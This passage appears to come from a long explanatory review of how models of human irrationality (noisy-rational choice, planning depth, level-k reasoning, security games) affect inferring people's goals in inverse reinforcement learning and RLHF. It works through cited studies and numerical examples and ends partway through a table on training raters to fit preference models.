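A program can predict a beginner's mistakes even when its errors have different causes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes the player's rating as an input, in positions where it predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers used the network's internal activity to tell whether a position contained features such as a threatened piece, and they were right about 96% of the time whatever the rating. Retraining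 only the network's last layer raised its share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. The network therefore had information about the threat but didn't use it, whereas a real beginner may never have noticed the threat.

### How far people look ahead

Laboratory tasks can show more about why people make planning errors, because researchers can make the tasks small enough to compute the best plan and then test different explanations. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move had a fixed gain or loss, and volunteers had to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, from two to eight. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140.

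The volunteers tended to stop considering a path once it reached a large loss. Psychologists call this pruning, because it is like cutting a branch off a tree of possible futures. A path that loses 70 and then gains 140 is worth 70. Someone who stops considering the path at the loss half the time values it on average at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, and so prefers a path worth 20.

A model that assumed people looked ahead to the end and then chose with some randomness ranked the chosen move higher 77% of the time. The best model did so 91% of the time. It assumed that people could stop looking ahead at any step, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss, and that they were drawn to boxes that had usually led to gains. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere.

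Pruning is a sensible shortcut if it costs little money. In the group with losses of 140, there was always an equally good path that avoided the large loss, so pruning cost the volunteers no money. In the other two groups it did cost them money, but the researchers found no sign that they pruned less. Ordinary loss aversion didn't explain the pattern either. The volunteers weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but including pruning still improved the model's fit after accounting for this.

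The attraction to familiar boxes also led people to make a simpler mistake. One move lost them 20 but often led to the gain of 140, and people rightly made it about 90% of the time when they had moves to spare. When they had only one move left, they didn't need to plan ahead to choose correctly. The other key would have earned them 20, but they still made the losing move on about 40% of trials.

People also look further ahead as they gain experience. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Their model of a player gives each position a rough score, searches the most promising continuations, drops the poor ones and sometimes overlooks a feature of the board. After they fitted it to some of the players' moves, it correctly predicted 41% of the players'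 other moves and did better than a model that always made an objectively correct move.

Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. Their playing strength rose by 90 rating points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Both also improved with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app. In a separate experiment, people planned further with 20 seconds per move than with 5, but they didn't play any better. Judging from the model's estimates, they also seem to have overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit.

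The researchers use a particular model to estimate planning depth from moves, so the trend is more reliable than the specific depths. Their estimates of four to six moves are higher than players' own accounts and earlier studies suggest. They think this is partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled, while people stop sooner.

Beginners seem to look far fewer moves ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play board games once each, and nearly all the games were new to them. One model looked one step ahead and scored each move by how much it helped the player complete a line or stopped the opponent from doing so. It predicted people's moves better than a model that searched about five steps ahead and scored positions in a more sophisticated way. On average, the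 one-step model gave the moves people made about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper model did, and about twice as much as random choice did.

That model turns its scores into probabilities with the noisy-rational formula. The formula can therefore work well in a planning task if its values are ones the person could plausibly have worked out. But the designer then has to know how far ahead the person looks, which depends on their experience, the time available and the task. Latent inference budget models are designed to estimate this from behaviour.

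### Guessing what other people will do

When several people act at once, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This assumes that everyone chooses exactly optimally, and Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* that it often predicts people poorly.

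Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published an example in 2001, using a version of matching pennies. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. The first gets 80 cents if the choices match and 40 cents if they differ, and the second gets the reverse. In equilibrium each chooses heads half the time, and people did roughly that. Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's payoff for two heads to $3.20. The equilibrium still has the first player choosing heads half the time, because the second player's payoffs haven't changed and the second player could exploit any other mixture. In the experiment, 96% of first players chose heads.

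Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, applies the noisy-rational formula to both players. Each player's values depend on how often the other chooses each option, so the two sets of probabilities have to agree. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and values are in cents, then

p = logistic(β · (320q − 40))

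q = logistic(β · (40 − 80p))

At β = 0.05, both equations hold when p is about 82% and q is about 22%. Unlike the Nash equilibrium, the model therefore predicts that the first player will favour the side with the big prize. It underestimates how strongly, because no value of β raises p above about 85%. Among the second players, 16% chose heads, which is closer to the Nash prediction of 12.5% than to the model's 22%.

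Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players know how often the others make each mistake. That is plausible for people who have played many times but much less so for strangers playing once. Level-k reasoning drops this assumption. A level-0 player ignores the others, and modellers usually treat that player's choice as random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

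The usual illustration is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-1 player expects the others to guess randomly, which gives an average of 50, and so picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Only someone who repeated this reasoning forever would reach the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone picks zero.

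When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in 1995, the average first guess was about 37, so the best guess was about 24. A machine that modelled the others as perfectly rational would have picked zero and lost, much as the agent in the *Overcooked* example chose the wrong job because it overestimated its partner. Guesses fell towards zero when people played again, so the equilibrium predicted the trend better than it predicted the first guesses.

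Level-k players have the odd belief that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. The model has one parameter, the average number of steps in the population. If this is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1. Their guesses would average 40, so the level-2 player picks 27. The average guess across all levels is about 33, fairly close to Nagel's result.

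Both models still assume that anyone above level 0 makes an exact best reply. Their "quantal" versions replace this assumption with the noisy-rational formula, so a level-2 player usually makes a good reply to the lower levels, but not always the best one. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the main models by fitting each to part of the data from published experiments with two-player games and testing it on the rest. They concluded that quantal cognitive hierarchy was the best available model for games that people play only once.

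That model's success supports noisy choice only in combination with limited reasoning about other people. The modeller must also decide what level-0 players do, and every higher level depends on that decision. Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that few people choose completely at random, and propose that level-0 players respond to simple features of the payoffs instead.

### Guarding against human attackers

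Security planning has provided a practical test of whether the noisy-rational model predicts people better than exact optimality does. An airport with too few guards to cover every terminal can assign them at random, giving some terminals a higher chance of being guarded than others. Early planning software, including the ARMOR system at Los Angeles International Airport, assumed that an attacker would learn these chances by watching and then pick the target with the highest expected utility.

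A guard schedule designed for a perfect attacker can work much less well against an imperfect one. Suppose one guard covers two terminals. If the attacker doesn't meet the guard, the attacker gains 6 at terminal A or 3 at terminal B, and the airport loses 10 at A or 1 at B. If they meet, the attacker gains nothing and the airport loses nothing. When the guard is at A just over two-thirds of the time, a perfect attacker slightly prefers B, and the airport's expected loss is about 0.67. But the two targets are worth almost the same to the attacker, so a noisy-rational attacker chooses each about half the time, and the expected loss rises to about 2.

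If the guard is at A 90% of the time instead, B is clearly the better target. An attacker with β = 1 now chooses A only 11% of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.91. The downside of this caution is small, because a perfect attacker would cause a loss of 0.90 instead of 0.67.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested the idea in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), using an online game based on the airport's eight terminals. Players chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. They could see the chance that each gate had a guard and what they would win or lose there. For example, one gate had a guard 59% of the time. Choosing it won 8 points if it had no guard and lost 3 if it did, for an average gain of about 1.5 points. Schedules designed for noisy-rational attackers protected the gates better than schedules designed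 for perfectly rational ones, schedules based on prospect theory, and COBRA, the previous best method against human attackers.

The noisy-rational model was useful here but not accurate. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) checked its predictions in 100 versions of the game with different payoffs. The predictions were statistically compatible with the players' actual choices in only 8. The model had also been outperformed by a method called MATCH, which doesn't try to predict the attacker's mistakes. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake, in proportion to how much the attacker loses by it.

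Nguyen and colleagues responded by keeping the exponential formula and replacing expected utility with a simple weighted sum:

value = −9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

Under expected utility, a guard matters more at a gate with a bigger prize, because the player has more to lose. In the weighted sum, whose weights were estimated from 33 people's choices, an extra 10 percentage points on the chance of a guard puts players off as much as losing 2.7 points of reward, whatever the size of the prize. This makes little sense as a way of maximising winnings, but the weighted sum's predictions were compatible with the players' choices in 51 of the 100 versions of the game.

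The researchers then compared schedules based on the weighted sum with MATCH in 22 new versions of the game. The weighted sum protected the gates significantly better in 13 versions and significantly worse in one. Much of this advantage disappeared when they gave MATCH the same weighted sum and tuned its settings. MATCH then did significantly better in three versions and significantly worse in five.

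People playing online for a small bonus may not behave like serious attackers, so Nguyen and colleagues also recruited current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts chose more rationally than the online players. The schedules based on the weighted sum, with weights learned from the online players, still did significantly better against the experts than schedules that assumed a perfect attacker. They also did better than MATCH, but by a smaller margin.

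## What happens to an inferred goal when the model of the person is wrong?

Suppose a person can walk one step to a prize worth 2 or three steps to a prize worth 5, and discounts rewards by 0.5 a step. At the start, the near prize is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to them and the far one 0.5³ × 5 = 0.625, so they take the near one. An observer who assumes that the person plans perfectly with a discount factor of 0.95 will reason that they would do this only if

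0.95 × near ≥ 0.95³ × far

and will conclude that the far prize is worth at most 1.11 times the near one. In fact it is worth 2.5 times as much.

Allowing for random error doesn't rescue the observer. If the person follows the noisy-rational formula with β = 1, they take the near prize 59% of the time. Suppose the observer sees enough choices to learn that figure exactly, and also knows β and the value of the near prize. The gap between the two discounted values must then be 0.375:

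0.95 × 2 − 0.95³ × far = 0.375

This gives the far prize a value of 1.78. The observer now ranks the two prizes in the wrong order, and more data of the same kind won't correct that. A machine that relied on this ranking and could hand over either prize immediately would hand over the one worth 2, which the person values less.

The size of the mistake depends on how wrong the assumption is. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.6, the same calculation gives 3.82, and at 0.51 it gives 4.86. In this example, a small error in the model of the person produces a small error in the inferred goal. It matters whether this holds in general, because no model of a person will be exactly right.

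### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues studied a learner that picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable. They measured the mismatch between true and assumed behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. The divergence is zero when the true and assumed probabilities are identical.

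Their first result is that when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the person's behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Large numbers are best if θ is near 1, and small ones if θ is near 0. The learner observes a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact the person's θ is near 0, but they also have an unusual preference for a very narrow range of numbers next to 1. The range is so narrow that they hardly ever pick from it, so their behaviour diverges very little from the assumed model. But the learner's inference depends only on the probability density at the observed number, which this preference has greatly increased.

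For this to happen, the quirk has to sit exactly on the recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues think that is unlikely in practice. Their second result rules such cases out by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that, as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

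(2/c) × D

where D is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits. A large c means that a wrong θ fits the behaviour noticeably worse than the right one.

This guarantee can be too loose to be useful. Suppose that in the opening case β = 1 and the observer knows the far prize is worth between 0 and 5. Then c is about 0.003, because heavy discounting means the size of the far prize barely affects the person's choices, and D is about 0.83. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 23 in the value of a prize that can't be worth more than 5, while the actual error is 3.2.

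The log-concavity condition can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Under log-concavity, once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again. The same pattern can arise whenever a move keeps two options open, because the value of the move is then the value of the better option.

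They also derived limits on D for particular biases. If the learner has the wrong discount factor,

D ≤ 2 × actions × largest reward × |γ_assumed − γ_true| / ((1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_true))

With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the formula's upper limit on the divergence is 33. A divergence that large would mean the person routinely did things the learner gave a probability of less than one in a hundred trillion. So the formula guarantees that the error shrinks as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, but not that any particular error is small.

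The experiments were more encouraging than the formulas. In the first set, simulated people crossed small grids where they could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a different direction than intended. Some of these people underestimated that chance and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was close and safe. Others discounted future rewards too heavily and stopped at the waypoint. The learner assumed noisy rationality and inferred the goal's value from their behaviour. Small divergences between the assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

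Hong and colleagues found the same in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from flights by simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or hadn't finished training. The researchers then recorded ten real people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. They trained a network to copy these flights and treated the copy as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of assumed models that mixed this copy with near-optimal flying. The larger the human share, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

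In all these tests the learner had to infer only one number. The human test also improved the assumed model in an unusually convenient way, by mixing in more of the behaviour that had generated the data. A designer who corrects one bias but leaves another in place cannot be sure that the inferred goal will improve.

### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which mistakes about a person are harmless, assuming that the learner has unlimited data and knows the person's policy exactly. They used two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stricter one requires it to rank every possible policy in the same order. They applied both to exact optimality, the noisy-rational model and maximum causal entropy, the model behind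 the soft Bellman equations.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | None | None |
| Noisy-rational | Any pattern of mistakes, provided the best action is the most frequent one in every state and every action has some chance | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

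An advantage of the noisy-rational model is that it can identify the best policy whatever the exact pattern of a person's mistakes, as long as the person usually does the right thing. Many systematic errors break that condition. For example, a chess player may usually grab a pawn and lose the queen, or a commuter may take the longer route every day because they have never looked at a map.

The stricter standard matters when a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among others. That choice depends on how the other policies compare, and the noisy-rational model compares them reliably only if everything in it except β is correct.

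An inferred goal can also fail when the situation changes, even if the person behaved exactly as the model assumed. Skalse and Abate show that if the reward function can take any form, none of the three models guarantees that the inferred reward gives the best policy once the discount factor or the dynamics (the probabilities of what each action leads to) change. This weakens the argument for inferring goals to predict behaviour in new situations.

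### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

The table leaves out errors about the discount factor and the dynamics, and none of the three models is robust to either. For example, any reward function can be altered by adding a bonus of 90 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is discounted to 90 at the moment of entry, so it cancels the bonus and their behaviour doesn't change. A learner that assumes 0.9 therefore can't distinguish the original reward function from the altered one. But for someone with a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty is discounted to only 95, so entering the room lowers their return by 5.

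The bonus and the penalty can be as large as we like. With a bonus of 900,000 and a penalty of a million, a person whose discount factor is 0.901 instead of 0.9 loses 1,000 by entering, which could outweigh everything else they care about. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping.

Errors about the dynamics cause similar problems. If an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, adding 100 to the reward for reaching A and subtracting 100 from the reward for reaching B leaves the action's average reward unchanged. If the chance of A is really 51%, the same change raises that average by 2.

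These examples show that the inferred reward can be wrong, but the 2023 analysis only classified two reward functions as equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish large errors from small ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in reverse. It proves that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more.

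They also proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward is safe against small changes in the observed policy. For example, one person might prefer coffee very slightly and take it 50.1% of the time, while another prefers tea very slightly and takes coffee 49.9% of the time. They behave almost identically but have opposite rankings. If both are close to indifferent, neither loses much by getting the wrong drink. But someone with strong preferences and a very low β would behave the same way and could lose a lot.

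Skalse and Abate criticise earlier work by Hong and colleagues for using squared distance to measure how much two reward functions disagree. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences the same but can make this distance large. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for not establishing when strong log-concavity holds.

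The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In the opening case, the observer knew where the prizes were and had only one value to find. The reward could not include hidden bonuses or charges, so the error shrank smoothly as the assumed discount factor became more accurate. The grids and the landing game were similar. Skalse and Abate allow the reward function to take almost any form and consider the worst one that fits. They accept that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of their counterexamples, but the designer then has to be sure that the true reward is among those that remain, which it would not be if the person in the opening case also disliked walking.

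### Learning more from an irrational person

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the learner knows how that person is irrational.

In the opening case, for example, suppose the far prize may be worth 3, 5 or 9. A person with a discount factor of 0.95 takes it in all three cases, so an observer learns nothing about its value from their choice. A person with a discount factor of 0.5 takes it only if it is worth 9. An observer who knows about this heavy discounting and sees them take the near prize can rule out 9.

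Chan and colleagues give a similar example from driving. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether they prefer high or low speeds. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference. Random error can also help an observer estimate how much better one option is than another, because a noisy chooser makes more mistakes when the gap in value is small, while a perfect chooser always takes the better option.

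To test this more broadly, the researchers changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Replacing the maximum over actions with a noisy choice gives random error. Changing the transition probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an exaggerated sense of control, and changing the discounting gives short-sightedness. They also simulated people who weight losses more than gains, and people who care about the best moment of an experience instead of its total. Each simulated person acted in 20 randomly generated environments. A learner that was given the person's bias used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions.

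With 30 observed steps, the learner did better with a biased person than with a rational one for at least one strength of every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses. Optimism at a particular strength was the most informative. This comparison favours biased people because it uses the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. A designer also can't choose which biases people have. Still, the result shows that bias by itself doesn't make a person's goals impossible to infer.

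But when the learner treated a biased person as noisy-rational, Chan and colleagues found that it could do worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. The same happens with the three possible prizes. Suppose the far prize is worth 5, all three values start equally likely, and the observer assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. After the person takes the near prize once, the probability of the true value falls from 33% to 20%. After three such choices, it is below 2%, and the observer is almost certain that the far prize is worth 3.

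A designer may not need to know exactly how strong a person's bias is. In the simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still outperformed one that assumed noisy rationality.

### False beliefs and abandoned plans

Hyperbolic discounting, unlike a constant discount factor of 0.5, can lead a person to make a plan and then abandon it, so their early and late actions seem to point to different goals. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that allows for both hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs.

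In the main example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Suppose she values the café at 10 and doughnuts at 6, and divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. At the start, the shop is five steps away and the café seven, so the doughnuts are worth 6/6 = 1 and the café 10/8 = 1.25, and she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, two steps away, is worth 10/3, or about 3.3. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee this reversal. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, has similar preferences but foresees the reversal, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

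No consistent goal explains Alice's route, since a shorter route led to an identical doughnut shop. A learner whose model of her leaves out hyperbolic discounting has to treat part of her walk as random error. If the model allows for naive planning, the learner can use the whole walk to infer, with the numbers above, that she values doughnuts at between 3.3 and 7.5. It can therefore conclude that she prefers the café, but not by much.

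Evans and colleagues also gave their learner three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. That probability is barely better than even, so modelling time inconsistency mainly prevented a confident mistake, although the probability rises if the learner's prior gives less weight to very noisy behaviour.

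False beliefs are another possible explanation for a person's behaviour. Suppose there is also a noodle shop, which is closed. Beth's detour could then mean that she was avoiding temptation, that she was behaving randomly, or that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The learner spreads its probability across all three because the walk alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

The researchers asked 120 people to rate explanations for walks like these, after showing them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. People gave their highest ratings to giving in to temptation as the explanation for Alice's walk and to avoiding temptation for Beth's. This supports the learner as a model of how onlookers reason but, like the earlier studies of onlookers, it can't show that the inferences are correct.

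### Options the person never considered

The learner also needs a list of what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when that list is wrong. In its example, a supermarket sells an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. Since they saw only one option, their choice carries no information about what they like. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

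Freedman and colleagues simulated people who each had a list of possible routes across a grid containing lava and always demonstrated the best one. A robot then inferred their goals using a different list, and the researchers measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. They ran 24 cases for each way the lists could differ. The typical loss was zero for every kind of difference, because the two robots often chose the same plan.

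The averages varied much more. If the best route was on both lists, the average loss was within 0.04 of zero. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is exactly zero if the person would choose the same route from either list and the lists are equally likely to be swapped, because swapping them turns any loss into an equal gain. If the robot's list contained everything on the person's list plus the best route, which the person's list lacked, the average loss was 0.23. If each list also contained routes that the other lacked, the average was 2.06 and the worst case 24.7.

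The large losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst route on the robot's list. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad routes and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. If the robot's list leaves out the other bad route and includes several shorter and safer ones, the robot infers that the person prefers long routes through lava. The person actually wants to avoid lava, and better evidence about β would not correct the robot's error.

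Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards long lists. If the robot's list includes everything the person considered, it will usually contain at least one route worse than the chosen one, which stops the robot from learning the exact opposite of what the person wants. But this protection requires the person to have had at least two options. The shopper had only one, so the robot wasn't protected even though its list was already too long.

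### Separating beliefs from preferences

In the examples of the closed noodle shop and the unnoticed peanuts, the person's beliefs about the world differ from the observer's. Rawat and Rust explain why choices alone can't reveal both those beliefs and the person's preferences. With ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten independent probabilities, from which the observer would have to infer 20 rewards, 180 independent probabilities describing what the person thinks each action leads to, and a discount factor.

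Economists usually solve this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that methods that learn directly from recorded outcomes, without modelling beliefs, also make it implicitly. Under rational expectations, someone's walk to a closed noodle shop can only be explained as a preference for walking there or as noise.

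The alternative is to use information from elsewhere. If the reward is already known, the observer can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers simply want to win the game. They could then estimate how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances, and they attributed poor choices of direction to distorted beliefs. The observer can also watch the same person in two environments. Work from 2021 proved that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the environments' dynamics differ enough and the observer knows the person's beliefs and discount factor.

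A person's beliefs may also change during observation. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, earlier methods that allowed for uncertain or error-prone people still assumed that a person's policy stayed fixed. If the policy changes as the person learns, a goal inferred by averaging their early and late choices reflects both what they wanted and what they didn't yet know.

When several people interact, each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. *MA-UITD* (2026) describes a method for inferring goals from recordings of such groups. For each person and action, the method estimates how much of each reward feature, such as progress or closeness to others, the action will eventually bring, averaged over that person's predictions of the others' behaviour. The action's value is the sum of these estimates, weighted by how much the person cares about each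 feature. The method therefore represents the person's expectations separately from their preferences.

Even when the formula separates what a person wants from what they expect, the learner may attribute behaviour to the wrong one. A driver who brakes early at a junction may expect the other car to pull out, or may expect it to wait but dislike being close to it. Both explanations fit the braking, so the learner's choice between them depends on what it assumes the driver predicts.

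## Do people who rate AI answers behave as the model says?

RLHF applies the noisy-rational model to people who rate AI answers, often for pay. The standard recipe uses a single β, which implies that all raters are equally reliable, and as reliable on tax law as on birthday poems. It also assumes that all raters judge by the same reward, and that their chance of choosing the worse answer depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Under these assumptions, tone and layout can affect a rater's choice only if they are part of what makes an answer good.

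### How often raters agree

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022, pairs of labellers picked the same answer about 73% of the time. At Anthropic that year, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. The noisy-rational model can produce figures like these. If every rater independently picks the better answer 84% of the time, two raters agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, of comparisons.

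Raters would agree equally often if they all preferred the same answer but each clicked the other by mistake 16% of the time, or if 84% of them always wanted one answer and 16% always wanted the other. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that choices between two answers can't identify different types of rater. Identifying them would require raters to rank at least three answers.

Agreement also depends on what raters have to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, raters scored 0.94 on whether the text refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Raters can see a refusal at a glance but have to work to check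 facts, so one β does not fit both kinds of judgement well.

Raters differ from one another too. Xing measured this with data from a perception experiment with known right answers. Its 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. When the bars differed by one step, the fitted curves imply that the least reliable participant chose correctly about 61% of the time and the most reliable about 94%. Judging tilted bars is very different from judging essays, so the spread among people who rate AI answers could be smaller or larger.

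### Confident mistakes

Hosking and colleagues also had a separate group of crowdworkers score the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and contradictions of the source material lowered it much less. Raters may care less about these errors, but a second experiment suggests that they often failed to notice them.

In that experiment, the researchers gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. They compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples for each kind of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more so in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers.

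One weakness is that the researchers knew what they were testing when they did their checks. The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores is also ambiguous, because a good answer may be right to sound confident. The result for cautious answers is harder to explain away, since the crowdworkers' error reports moved in the opposite direction from the researchers' own.

One fault in an answer also affects how raters judge its other qualities. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it.

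Raters' preference for confident prose is especially problematic for RLHF because the fitted model may show no sign of it. Xing shows that if raters in effect add a fixed bonus to every answer that sounds confident, the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices perfectly. The learned reward is then the true reward plus the bonus, and more data of the same kind will only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

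### Judging a course of action

When raters compare clips of behaviour, such as a robot at work, it is less obvious what they are comparing. Most systems assume that raters add up the rewards collected during each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. Only the second car has lost points so far, so the first clip has the higher total reward.

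Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

where V is the value of a situation to someone who acts perfectly from then on. The speeding car has high regret because its final situation is so bad. The rest of the model stays the same, with the noisy-rational formula applied to regret instead of summed reward.

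Knox and colleagues tested both versions of the model on 1,812 choices that 50 people made between clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost a point or two for each move. The regret version gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward version and 50% for a coin toss. Regret fits the choices better, but neither version predicts individual choices well.

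With about 90 comparisons or fewer, the reward learned through regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward version. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward version, which did worse than random driving without that data.

One reason is that a constant added to every step's reward cancels when the model compares the summed rewards of two clips with the same number of steps. Such comparisons therefore can't determine whether each step earns or loses a point. If a learner wrongly infers that steps earn points, the best plan under its learned reward is to drive around forever and never deliver anything.

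*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The number it learns as a step's reward is then actually the step's advantage, which is its value minus that of the best available action. Perfect steps get zero and all others get less. A machine can act well by always taking the step with the highest number, but small errors matter more if it adds the numbers up as rewards. For example, if the learned number for perfect steps is slightly above zero, the machine again gains by never finishing.

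The distinction between regret and reward mostly doesn't matter for ordinary ratings of chatbot answers. Two answers to the same prompt have the same starting value, so if nothing follows them, the one with less regret is also the one with more reward. The distinction does matter for robots and for language models that carry out long tasks as agents.

### Training people to fit the model

Designers could also keep the formula and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, taught people to calculate it, or reworded the question. For instance, to encourage people to judge by summed reward, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

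| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes | Slightly, not significantly |

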